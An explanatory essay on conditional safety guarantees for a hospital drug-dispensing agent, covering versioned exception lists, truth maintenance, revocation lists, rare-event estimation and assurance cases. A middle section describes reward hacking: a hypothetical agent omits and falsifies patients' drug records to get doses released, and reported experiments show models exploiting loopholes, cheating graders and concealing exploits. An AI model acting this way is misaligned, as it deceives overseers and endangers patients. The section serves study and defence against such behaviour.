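Ann's family will want to know what the hospital had promised her. The proof that the drug agent is safe has three premises, and the hospital may have to replace two of them whenever it finds a new exception. A certificate should name those premises, including the version of the exception list, because "The drug agent is proved safe" is misleading on its own: it sounds like a promise to every patient on every day.

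### One guarantee for each list

Such a certificate has to separate the doses that the agent handled under different lists. From here on, let E1 describe only the doses handled while list 1 was in force, and E2 only those handled under list 2, so that both can be true. The hazard claims H1 and H2 still cover all prescribed doses. Let S1 and S2 be the claims that no dose released under list 1, or under list 2, harms the patient. The hospital then has two conditional guarantees:

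- **G1.** If R, E1 and H1 hold, then S1 holds.
- **G2.** If R, E2 and H2 hold, then S2 holds.

The general form is "if R, E_v and H_v hold, then S_v holds", where v is the version. If the release rule R changes too, it needs its own version number.

After Ann's injury, the hospital must withdraw its statement that R, E1 and H1 all hold. It made that statement, at least by implication, when it called the agent safe, and nobody had proved it. The injury gives the hospital no reason to withdraw G1, which is a separate statement, because a classical theorem stays proved whatever new facts are found.

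The agent was using list 1 when it released the dose that injured Ann, so only G1 applies to that dose. Since H1 was false, nothing follows from G1 about the dose. G1 is still useful after the accident because the engineers can reason backwards from the failure of S1 to conclude that at least one of R, E1 and H1 must have failed. If the logs show that the agent obeyed R and E1, the engineers can stop looking for a bug.

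Suppose a doctor prescribes Ann the same drug under list 2 while she is still taking the second drug. Under E2 the agent blocks the dose, so under R it doesn't release it. This result doesn't depend on H2, but the safety of her other prescriptions does. If Ann has weak kidneys and is prescribed a drug that is dangerous for people with that condition, but she isn't allergic to it and it doesn't interact with her other drugs, the agent will release it and G2 won't protect her. The hospital can therefore promise Ann quite firmly that the same accident won't happen again, but it can be much less firm about other accidents.

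The name of the list must identify one exact text. If the certificate refers to "the current exception list", its meaning changes with every edit. The same happens if the engineers use the word Listed throughout the proof to make it easier to maintain, because the theorem's wording then stays the same when the list changes. A version number is enough if nobody can edit a list once it has been numbered. A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text, is stricter, because in practice changing a single entry changes the hash. It can be too strict, because sorting the list alphabetically also changes the hash, although the agent blocks the same doses as before.

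### Where to put the "if"

In classical logic, "a and b imply c" means the same as "a implies that if b, then c", so a certificate could use either form. In nonmonotonic reasoning the two forms differ in meaning, and a hospital that mixes them up could mislead its patients.

Kraus and colleagues, who write α |~ γ for "if α, normally γ", accept the first of these inferences and reject the second:

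- From α ∧ β |~ γ, infer α |~ (β → γ).
- From α |~ (β → γ), infer α ∧ β |~ γ.

To see why the first is sound, suppose α ∧ β |~ γ. Whenever γ is true, "if β, then γ" is also true, so α ∧ β |~ (β → γ). When β is false, "if β, then γ" is true automatically, so α ∧ ¬β |~ (β → γ). The conclusion is the same whether or not β holds, so it follows from α alone.

The counterexample to the second inference is about penguins. Birds normally fly, so "if it is a penguin, it flies" is normally true of a bird. But penguins don't normally fly. Kraus and colleagues remark that the example doesn't depend on the fact that birds are normally not penguins.

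Accepting the second inference would rule out nonmonotonic reasoning. "Birds normally fly" gives "birds normally satisfy 'if it is a penguin, it flies'", and the second inference would turn this into "penguins normally fly". The same two steps work for any conclusion and any extra condition, so new information could never remove a conclusion. Kraus and colleagues prove that, given the rules of their weakest system, the second inference is equivalent to monotonicity.

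Suppose the hospital believes that prescribed doses are normally harmless. It follows that a prescribed dose normally satisfies "if it interacts with another drug, it is harmless". The hospital could print that sentence in a leaflet and defend it on technical grounds, but Ann would take it to mean her two drugs were safe together.

Some formal systems make Ann's mistake automatically. Kraus and colleagues show that in circumscription, the natural ways of writing the two forms are logically equivalent, so distinguishing them requires extra machinery. In Reiter's default logic, the hospital could adopt "if it interacts, it is harmless" as a default. If the record then shows that Ann's drugs interact, the system concludes that her dose is harmless, unless it has information to the contrary.

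G2 avoids the problem because it is a classical theorem with all its conditions among the premises. It also holds within a nonmonotonic system. If α logically implies γ, then α |~ γ holds in every system that Kraus and colleagues consider, and adding further conditions to α does not change this. The truth of H2 is in doubt, but pharmacologists can debate it without affecting the theorem.

Even the first inference depends on what "normally" means. Kraus and colleagues point out that the argument from two cases fails if α |~ γ means "if α is all I know, it is sensible to suppose γ". Hospital records are easily read this way. Suppose that half of all patients carry a gene variant, but the hospital tests for it only after a bad reaction to a drug. If all we know about a patient is that she carries the variant, somebody must have tested her, so she has probably had a bad reaction. Yet it would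 be foolish to suppose of every new patient that if she carries the variant, she has had a bad reaction. Kraus and colleagues recommend making the hidden "I know that" explicit. The hospital's certificate should therefore state whether it covers patients who *have* no allergy or patients whose *record* shows none.

### Labels for conclusions

With five premises, anyone can see which guarantee depends on what. With hundreds of theorems, the hospital needs a truth maintenance system, a program that records how each conclusion was reached. The most suitable design comes from de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*. It uses five terms:

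- An **assumption** is a decision to treat something as true.
- A **justification** records that some statements together support another, for example R, E1, H1 ⇒ S1.
- An **environment** is a set of assumptions.
- A **nogood** is an environment that leads to a contradiction.
- A statement's **label** is a list of environments from which the statement follows.

The program keeps every label sound, consistent, complete and minimal. A label is sound if the statement follows from each environment in it, and consistent if none of those environments contains a nogood. It is complete if any other consistent environment that supports the statement contains one in the label. It is minimal if no environment in the label contains another, so that none includes unnecessary assumptions.

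For the drug agent, the assumptions are R, E1, E2, H1 and H2, and there are three justifications:

- R, E1, H1 ⇒ S1
- R, E2, H2 ⇒ S2
- H1 ⇒ H2

The last one is correct because H2 is a weaker claim than H1.

To compute a statement's label, the program goes through the statement's justifications. For each one, it takes every combination of one environment from each supporting statement's label and merges the environments in that combination. It then deletes any merged environment that contains a nogood or another merged environment. H2 has two environments, {H2} and {H1}, since one can assume it directly or derive it from H1. S2 therefore also has two, {R, E2, H2} and {R, E2, H1}.

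Now the engineers enter the reports on Ann's case. If the hospital treats the reports as certain, H1 alone contradicts them, so {H1} is a nogood and the program deletes every environment that contains H1.

| Statement | Label without Ann's case | Label with Ann's case |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | {H2}, {H1} | {H2} |
| S1 | {R, E1, H1} | Empty |
| S2 | {R, E2, H2}, {R, E2, H1} | {R, E2, H2} |

S1 has lost its only support. S2 has one environment left, {R, E2, H2}, which is the list of premises in G2. The justification R, E1, H1 ⇒ S1 is still recorded, just as G1 is still a theorem. An auditor can check whether S2 follows from the assumptions they accept by seeing whether those include R, E2 and H2, without rerunning any proof.

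If the hospital doesn't trust Ann's allergy test, it can add an assumption T, that the test was right, and replace the nogood {H1} with {H1, T}. {R, E1, H1} is also a nogood, because those three imply S1, which the cabinet's log and the ward's report show is false. S1 still has no support, but S2 has both of its environments back. The one containing H1 is useful only to someone who rejects the test. While the laboratory repeats the test, the hospital can work out what follows if the first result was right and what follows if it was wrong.

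Jon Doyle's 1979 system could not do this, because it keeps a single consistent set of beliefs. As de Kleer summarises it, every statement is either "in" or "out". A justification has two lists, and it supports its conclusion when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. The release rule fits this format well, since it releases the dose if Prescribed is in and Blocked is out. H1 could be in as long as "somebody has refuted H1" is out. When Ann's case causes a contradiction, the program traces it back to statements that, like H1, depend on another statement being out, and picks one to reject. If it picks H1, it brings "somebody has refuted H1" in, so H1 goes out, and S1 goes out with it. If the laboratory then finds that the test was wrong, restoring the earlier state is awkward.

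De Kleer grants that Doyle's older design is better suited to finding one solution and the newer one to finding them all. The agent at the cabinet needs a single decision about Ben's dose, so Doyle's design would suit it well. Certificate issuers need to know what each certificate depends on, so they are better off with the newer design's labels.

The program treats H1 and H2 as meaningless symbols, so it can't infer that one implies the other unless someone supplies the justification. Labels also tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex (DeCoste, 1991). If a theorem rests on ten facts, each with two independent sources, its label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. De Kleer considered the method practical even with a thousand assumptions, but only because most combinations never come up.

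The hospital can keep labels short by making each hazard claim a single assumption. But then if somebody discovers a new danger in one heart drug, H2 is false and S2 loses its support for every drug in the cabinet. If the hospital splits both H2 and S2 into separate claims for heart drugs, antibiotics and other drug types, the guarantee for antibiotics still holds. This adds a few symbols to the labels, which seems worthwhile.

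If a justification might turn out to be wrong, de Kleer advises including an extra assumption in it from the start and contradicting that assumption if the justification fails. Deleting the justification later can force the program to recompute a great many labels. G1 and G2 are theorems, so they don't need the extra assumption, but "The manufacturer's leaflet mentions no other dangers, so H2" should become "the leaflet mentions no other dangers *and is reliable*, so H2".

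### Numbered policies at Amazon

AWS, the Amazon company behind Cedar, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a formal policy and attaches version numbers to its logical conclusions. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a company grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. An employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Language models translate the exchange into premises (full time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). A solver then finds that the policy and the premises imply the claim, so the result is "valid".

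A valid result is a small conditional guarantee. It includes the premises and rules that prove the claim, with identifiers for each rule and its policy version. AWS recommends keeping the rules in a log for audits. After Ann's injury, a hospital with such a log could search it for every decision based on version 1.

Customers edit a draft of the policy and save numbered versions, which nobody can change. According to AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application*, saving a version requires the hash of the policy's definition, to make sure customers save exactly what they tested. If a colleague edits the draft after the test, the hashes no longer match. The instructions for connecting a policy to an application require a numbered version, and leaving out the number causes an error.

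The service supplies counterparts to R and E_v but none to the hazard claim. AWS acknowledges that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables can express. "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may come out valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The result will probably list the fake note among the premises that the service couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such premises as a warning. That advice would have been useful to Ann's hospital, because under a version 1 policy with no variable for interactions, her second drug would also have been listed as untranslated if somebody had mentioned it.

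If the premises contradict one another or the policy, the service returns "impossible" rather than "valid". Otherwise a solver could use the contradiction to "prove" that Ann's dose was harmless. The hospital should run the same check on G2, since a guarantee is useless if its premises can't all be true, even though it is technically valid.

The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the language models can mistranslate. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. A proof has no accuracy rate, so the figure is best read as measuring the whole process, including translation. A tool introduced in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) automatically rewrites variable descriptions to make translations less ambiguous.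 A new description can change who counts as "full time" even if every rule stays the same, so it should get a new version number, and someone should review the premises again.

The checks also don't block anything. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says they only return findings, which the customer's application has to act on. A hospital that used them would still have to make R true by building the cabinet properly.

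Editing the draft doesn't affect a policy already in use, which AWS presents as an advantage. For an exception list, this is also a danger. After the hospital saves version 2, the agent keeps using version 1 until somebody switches it over. In the meantime, every result would correctly name version 1, but patients like Ann would keep getting the drug.

### When a list goes out of date

Web browsers and other programs have long had to deal with outdated exception lists. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it receives a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Certificates expire, but sometimes the issuing authority has to cancel one early, for instance because somebody has stolen the key. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet standard for certificate revocation lists, which contain the serial numbers of cancelled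 certificates. A program accepts a properly signed, unexpired certificate unless its number is on the list, much as the hospital's agent releases a prescribed dose unless the exception list blocks it.

Under the standard, each revocation list includes:

- the name and signature of its issuer;
- a number;
- the date of issue;
- the date by which the next list will appear.

Each list also has a scope, such as all the certificates issued by one authority. Before relying on a certificate, a program must obtain a "suitably recent" list. Local policy defines that term, but it usually means the latest list. If the date for the next list has passed, the program fetches a current list and checks that the new list is still in date before continuing.

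The hospital could publish its exception list in the same way every morning at six. If a pharmacist confirms a new interaction at seven and nobody sends an emergency update, the agent may keep releasing the drug for another 23 hours. Cooper says revocations face the same delay, which can last an hour, a day or a week depending on how often the lists appear. Asking an online service about each certificate is faster, but the program then has to trust that service, whereas a signed list is safe to download even from an untrusted server.

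A next-update date limits only the time between the issuer's decision and its effect. A thief can use a stolen key for months before the owner notices, and until then even the newest list will omit it. Likewise, list 1 could have been only an hour old when the agent released Ann's dose. A fresh list would have protected her only if somebody had already known about the interaction.

If the agent's list is out of date and it can't get a new one, G2 still holds, because it is a theorem and contains no date. But if the chief pharmacist vouched for H2 only until the end of June, that assurance has expired by July 1. S2 may well still be true then, but nobody is vouching for it. The revocation standard has a status for this, "undetermined", which is separate from "revoked" and "unrevoked".

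The hospital should decide in advance how to treat undetermined doses. A dose that isn't urgent can wait for the new list. For an urgent dose, the agent can call a pharmacist, who takes responsibility for that one dose. If the hospital allows the agent to keep using the old list during a network failure, the log should show which doses the agent released without a current guarantee.

Two details of the standard would also suit an exception list. An issuer can mark an addition to the list's format as critical, and a program that can't process a critical addition must not use that list to determine whether a certificate is revoked. Cedar does the opposite when it skips a policy that it can't evaluate. If list 2 contains interactions and an old cabinet can't process them, the cabinet should reject the list and request help, since ignoring those entries would have the same effect as using list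 1. An issuer can also publish only the changes since an earlier list, but the update must identify the complete list it amends. Without that reference, a cabinet that had missed list 2 could add the new entries of list 3 to list 1 and keep releasing the drugs that list 2 had blocked.

### Is the guarantee empty?

A sceptic might reply that all this amounts to "the agent is safe unless something unlisted goes wrong", which is true of any agent.

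This criticism is fair for some wordings. Suppose the hospital defines an *unlisted exception* as a released dose that does harm even though no entry on the list applies to it. It can then prove that if there are no unlisted exceptions, no released dose does harm. The proof assumes only that the agent obeys its list, so it also holds for an agent with an empty list and access to poison. The hospital can find out whether the premise is true only by waiting to see whether anyone is harmed.

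G2 is still an improvement because H2 and S2 call for different evidence, even though R and E2 together make them equivalent for the prescribed doses that the agent handles. S2 is about what comes out of one cabinet, while H2 is about how drugs affect bodies, so pharmacologists can test H2 in trials and in other hospitals' records before anybody installs the cabinet. They don't need to know how the agent works, and the engineers who test R and E2 don't need to know pharmacology. The proof combines their results. This helps only a little when the proof has five steps, but with hundreds of interacting rules nobody could combine the results reliably by eye.

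So a guarantee has content only if people can check its premises without waiting for the harm it is meant to prevent. The agent must be able to tell whether an exception applies before it opens the cabinet. The exception "the drug interacts with something the patient takes" meets this requirement, but "the drug will disagree with this patient" doesn't. The evidence for H2 may well include injuries, for example to volunteers in a trial, but it mustn't depend on injuries to the patients the guarantee covers.

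The list must also be fixed in advance. If the certificate had said only "the exception list", the hospital could have added interactions the day after Ann's injury and claimed that her case had been an exception all along. The hash and date in the certificate prevent this. The agent released her dose under list 1, which doesn't include interactions, so H1 was false.

Finally, someone must be responsible for each premise. The signature on a revocation list identifies who must correct the list, though it doesn't make the list complete. If no pharmacist will sign H2, the hospital still has the theorem G2, but it should not tell patients that they are safe.

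A certificate that meets these requirements might read:

> No dose released under exception list 2 (hash 9f3c…) between June 1 and June 30 will cause an injury that needs treatment, provided that:
>
> - the agent obeys the release rule and list 2 (signed: head of engineering);
> - each patient's records show all their allergies and all the drugs they take (signed: ward manager);
> - prescribed doses cause such injuries only in patients with an allergy or an interaction (signed: chief pharmacist).

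If the hospital had issued a certificate like this for list 1, the certificate would still have been wrong about Ann, but her family could have seen which premise had failed and who had signed it.

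## How can unlisted exceptions be estimated or caught?

Even when a certificate names its premises, patients can't tell from it how likely those premises are to be false. Suppose that after Ann's injury, the hospital has a pharmacist check every dose the agent releases under list 2 before the patient takes it. The results of these checks could be used to estimate that likelihood.

Over the next 10,000 releases, no patient is injured, but the pharmacist stops nine doses that would have caused harm for reasons not on the list. Four were for patients who had already taken the same drug at home. The other five reasons came up once each: weak kidneys, pregnancy, a stomach ulcer, a rare enzyme deficiency, and a slow-release tablet that a nurse had crushed for a feeding tube. Each dose refutes H2, so the hospital adds all six reasons to make list 3 and writes a matching hazard claim, H3. List 3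 may still be missing other reasons.

### No injuries in 10,000 doses

Let θ be the probability that a dose injures the patient. If θ is the same for every dose and the doses are independent, the chance of n doses without an injury is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives, is the θ that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3/n.

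The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 doses, the bound is 0.03%, or three injuries in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the hospital would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 6%.

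The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose a new drug has harmed none of 100 patients, and an old one is known to harm 2%. The upper bound on the new drug's harm rate is 3%, so a hospital that treats the bound as the actual rate will stay with the old drug, even if the new one is far safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions and recommends using all the available information, which here would include the record of similar drugs.

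### Dangers seen only once

The rule of three ignores the nine doses that the pharmacist stopped, although they are the best evidence about H3. A method that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s does use them. The Good-Turing estimate is:

- chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / n.

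For the hospital this is 5/10,000, or one dose in 2,000. The harmless dose counts as one more type, which came up 9,991 times.

This works because only five of the 10,000 doses, those with a danger seen once, would each have brought a new type of danger if it had come last. If the order of the doses is random, the next dose has about the same chance, 0.05%, of bringing something new. This estimate is higher than the 0.03% bound, but they don't conflict, because the estimate is about unlisted dangers and the bound is about injuries with a pharmacist checking the doses.

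The estimate is rough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states a bound for independent cases, whatever the types and their frequencies. The chance that the true probability of an unseen type exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 10,000 doses and a 5% chance of being wrong, ε is 1.7 percentage points, more than thirty times the hospital's estimate.

If every observed danger had come up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and the confidence interval in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) would contain only zero. This wouldn't prove that a hospital's list is complete. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value, in relative terms, for every possible distribution of types.

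The estimate also depends on how the hospital sorts its cases. If it files all five dangers that were seen only once under "patient unfit for the drug", that type has come up five times and the estimate drops to zero, even though the hospital has learned nothing new. It should therefore decide on its categories before it counts.

### When both figures mislead

Both methods assume that the next dose resembles the earlier ones. If the hospital opens a children's ward, its 10,000 adult doses are weak evidence about the new patients. They are also weak evidence about a cabinet still running an out-of-date list. If the hospital kept list 2 but dismissed the pharmacist, it could expect about nine harmful doses in the next 10,000, three times the bound it had calculated.

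Dependent cases make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 doses went to 100 long-term patients, each of whom either tolerates the drug or doesn't. The hospital has only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%. Repeats also distort the Good-Turing estimate. If the patient with weak kidneys had come back for a second dose, that danger would no longer be among those seen once, and the estimate would fall to 0.04% even though nobody had looked at a new patient.

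Some harms go unnoticed, for example when a patient's kidneys fail slowly after they have gone home. If the ward's staff notice only one injury in ten, the bound on the true rate is 0.3%.

Neither figure accounts for how bad the harm is. If an unlisted danger kills one patient in 100,000, a hospital has about a 90% chance of seeing no such death in 10,000 doses. But if a thousand hospitals each release 10,000 doses a month with the same agent, the danger will kill about a hundred people a month. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would require following up three million doses and finding no deaths.

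### When somebody is looking for the gap

So far, unlisted dangers have turned up by chance. Someone who wants opioids to sell may instead study the exception list to find a case it omits. A combination that arises once in a million ordinary orders can then arise every day. Likewise, an attacker could trigger the WPA2 flaw on purpose, so Wi-Fi users could learn little about their risk from the number of accidental key reinstallations.

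Software can also search for unlisted exceptions. The agent at the cabinet only applies its rules, but suppose the hospital trains a second agent to prepare the orders and rewards it for every dose the cabinet releases within ten minutes. The second agent learns to leave a patient's other drugs off the order so that no interaction shows up. When the hospital requires a drug list, the agent copies one from an old admission. When the hospital requires the list to have today's date, the agent puts that date on the old list.

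The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, and when its programmers add a penalty for that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts looking for a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it.

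In general, in round i, the AI prefers an option Xᵢ that its designers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, and the AI behaves well for a while. Then it becomes more capable and thinks of more options. The one it most prefers, Xᵢ₊₁, is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the system must be searching for options that satisfy some criterion, so that whatever made X attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. Second, the domain must be too rich for those neighbours to be listed. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define checkmate precisely. Where the assumptions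 hold, Arbital recommends permitting only approved kinds of action instead of forbidding bad ones. For the order-preparing agent, the hospital could accept drug lists only from the pharmacy's own system.

The strongest reply comes from another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, in the comments on the page. He agrees that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but takes this as a reason not to build such systems. He thinks sensible developers will build AI that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal, so they won't face an endless series of patches. Yudkowsky answers that the alternatives Christiano favours will probably turn out to maximise something once somebody works out the details.

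### Do patched behaviours come back?

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including tricks that earn the score without doing the task (reward hacking). This is close to what Yudkowsky assumed, and experiments in 2026 tested what happens when people close these loopholes.

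In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in simulated institutions governed by written rules. Thirty-two of the 72 simulations used real regulations from which the researchers had removed later amendments. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of those that the amendments had closed. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch received no reward.

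Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. In the simulations about drug patents and credit cards, the model adapted to the wording of the patches but kept the underlying trick. The researchers explain that many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. The hospital's patches for the drug list had the same fault. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number of historical loopholes the model found.

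This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's mechanism, but not for how fast it would operate in a real institution. Language models wrote the patches in place of an institution, and a careful regulator might write better ones. The patches may also have helped, since most simulations reached their highest scores early and the later exploits often scored low.

Better patches can make a large difference. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had one AI attack the programs that grade coding tasks while another repaired them, over and over. They then tested the repaired graders on 102 tasks with stronger models, which they asked to cheat:

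| Success rate of Claude Opus 5 | Original graders | Separated graders | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without seeing the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating after reading the code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The middle column shows the effect of moving each grader to a separate workspace and letting in only files on an approved list, which is a form of Arbital's advice. When the models couldn't read the code, this more than halved Opus 5's cheating but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 23.2% to 19.9%. The first approved lists were deliberately broad, and the repairs narrowed some of them. After reading the final code, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in most attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40%. This is a reason for a hospital not to show the full exception list to anyone who might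 want to get round it, although auditors still need to see it.

Developers also screen tasks before training on them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used an agent to look for exploits over several rounds of repairs, then audited the training run. The audit found exploits in fewer than 2% of attempts throughout, but it may have missed others. According to a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of exploits that a model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% when a small training run put pressure on its written reasoning.

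A patch may not even stop the exploit that prompted it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined seven exploitable coding tasks that an AI judge had reported as repaired. When the researchers ran the new tests on the exploits, they found that only one task had been repaired. After every update, the hospital should rerun Ann's order to confirm that the agent still blocks the dose.

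Repeating the same search until nothing new appears doesn't help much either. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) tested an ice-hockey video game by training players to score goals. All 20 independent training runs ended with one of the same two shots, because those shots earned the most reward. If each shot came up at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a third would be zero. That may be right for a 21st run with the same setup, but it doesn't show that the game has no other weaknesses. To find more, the testers had to stop rewarding the shots they already knew.

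Methods that change what a model learns without listing exploits also give Christiano's reply some support. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained in the usual way cheated on 49.8% of coding answers under one prompt, by giving a wrong solution along with a fake test that passed it. A modified training method suppressed the cheating under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that exploited a loophole nearly every time when a sentence in their training instructions hinted at it, and almost never once the researchers removed the sentence. These small experiments on known loopholes suggest that the cycle of patches is avoidable in some systems, though developers who patch their graders are still in it.

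### Checking the premises while the agent runs

The hospital can also check its premises dose by dose, since some can't be settled any earlier. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that engineers can't confirm an assumption about a component's surroundings until they know where it will run. They propose proving the component correct under its assumptions before deployment, then monitoring the assumptions afterwards. The monitor also needs to be verified, because other software may change the data before the monitor reads it. For example, a monitor set up for milligrams will raise false alarms if another program has converted the data to micrograms.

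What a monitor can achieve depends on when the evidence arrives. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes detecting a violation, remedying it after it has happened, and preventing it beforehand. For the hospital's premises, the evidence arrives at different times:

| Premise | What the hospital can check before release | What it learns only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
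| The agent obeys the release rule and list 3 | Whether a second program reaches the same decision from the same list | Tablets are missing with no release in the log |
| The records show all allergies and drugs | Whether the patient confirms them | A patient reacts to a drug with no allergy on file |
| Prescribed doses harm only patients with a listed condition (H3) | Whether the patient resembles those in the evidence for H3 | A patient without any listed condition suffers harm |

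The last row is the hardest, because no sensor can detect an unknown danger. But if the trials behind H3 included only adults with healthy livers, the agent can refer everyone else to a pharmacist. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists such limits on where a system may operate among the things a monitor can check, but adds that not every verified property can be monitored directly. Ann might have passed this check too, if the trials had included patients on several drugs but none on her particular pair.

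Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, work out what a monitor needs to check when software controls something physical. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, the monitor has to check that the car can still stop in time. If it reacts only when the gap shrinks to a foot, a collision may already be unavoidable.

Two theorems concern the fallback, the action that takes over when a check fails. The first covers wrong decisions by the controller. If the system starts in a state that the safety proof covers, and the fallback substitutes a permitted action before the wrong one takes effect, the system stays in states that the proof covers. The second covers physical behaviour that departs from the model. Sensors detect such a departure only through its effects, so the theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback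 takes over where the departure began.

The drug cabinet can meet the first condition with a locked tray. The agent puts the dose in the tray, which opens only after a second program has checked the decision. Once the patient has swallowed the tablet, the hospital can treat a reaction but can't undo the release.

A fallback can also start too late because of how engineers wrote the specification. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) discusses a controller that must behave safely only if its surroundings behave as assumed. Such a controller can take an unsafe action before the monitor detects that the assumption has failed. Suppose the hospital's proof assumes that patients take no painkillers for six hours after a sedative. At noon the agent releases a sedative that is safe only on that assumption. If the patient takes a painkiller at two, the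 monitor raises the alarm then, but the sedative is already in the patient's blood.

The fallback must be safe in every situation where a check can fail. Keeping the cabinet shut isn't safe for urgent drugs, so their fallback has to be a pharmacist who can answer within minutes. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, so the agent should check a cancer drug and its protective drug together before it releases either.

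### Keeping a record of doubts

Engineers in safety-critical industries collect such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a claim like "this system is safe enough to use" with smaller claims and evidence. Anything that casts doubt on the argument is called a defeater. In defeasible logic, the word means only a rule that blocks a conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) counts conditions, assumptions and gaps in the evidence as defeaters. "Some patients have a dangerous condition that isn't on list 3" is a defeater for H3, and "the records omit drugs bought abroad" is a defeater for the premise about records.

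*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that safety assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions, which create false confidence if reviewers overlook them. Some organisations look for defeaters once, while others repeatedly return to the riskiest areas. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, requires a finished case to include a record of the defeaters that were answered, so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been considered.

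*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to the most capable AI systems. For each defeater, the safety team builds an argument that can establish whether it is true. A defeater drops out of the assessment if the team refutes it, but if the team sustains it, the argument or the AI system must change. The case is incomplete and doesn't support its main claim until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Because AI develops quickly and safety teams are short of time, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first.

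The hospital could refute the defeater about foreign drugs by interviewing patients and checking their bags, but it can't refute the one about unlisted conditions. It has to accept that one as a residual doubt and state the estimate of one dose in 2,000 alongside it. The accepted doubt should still stay open to review. *Defeater Cards* proposes recording how the team found, evaluated and resolved each defeater, partly because vague records make it easier to game an audit. It also notes that a case may need updating as data arrive from the field.

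Suppose a seventh danger turns up in the next 1,000 orders, and none of the five that had come up only once recurs. The defeater is now confirmed, so the chief pharmacist withdraws H3 and the hospital reopens every part of the case that relied on it. The residual doubt in the new case should be slightly larger than in the old one, even though the hospital will probably add the new danger to its list and its staff will probably feel safer. Six dangers have now come up once each in 11,000 orders, which raises the estimated chance of yet another from 0.050% to 0.055%.
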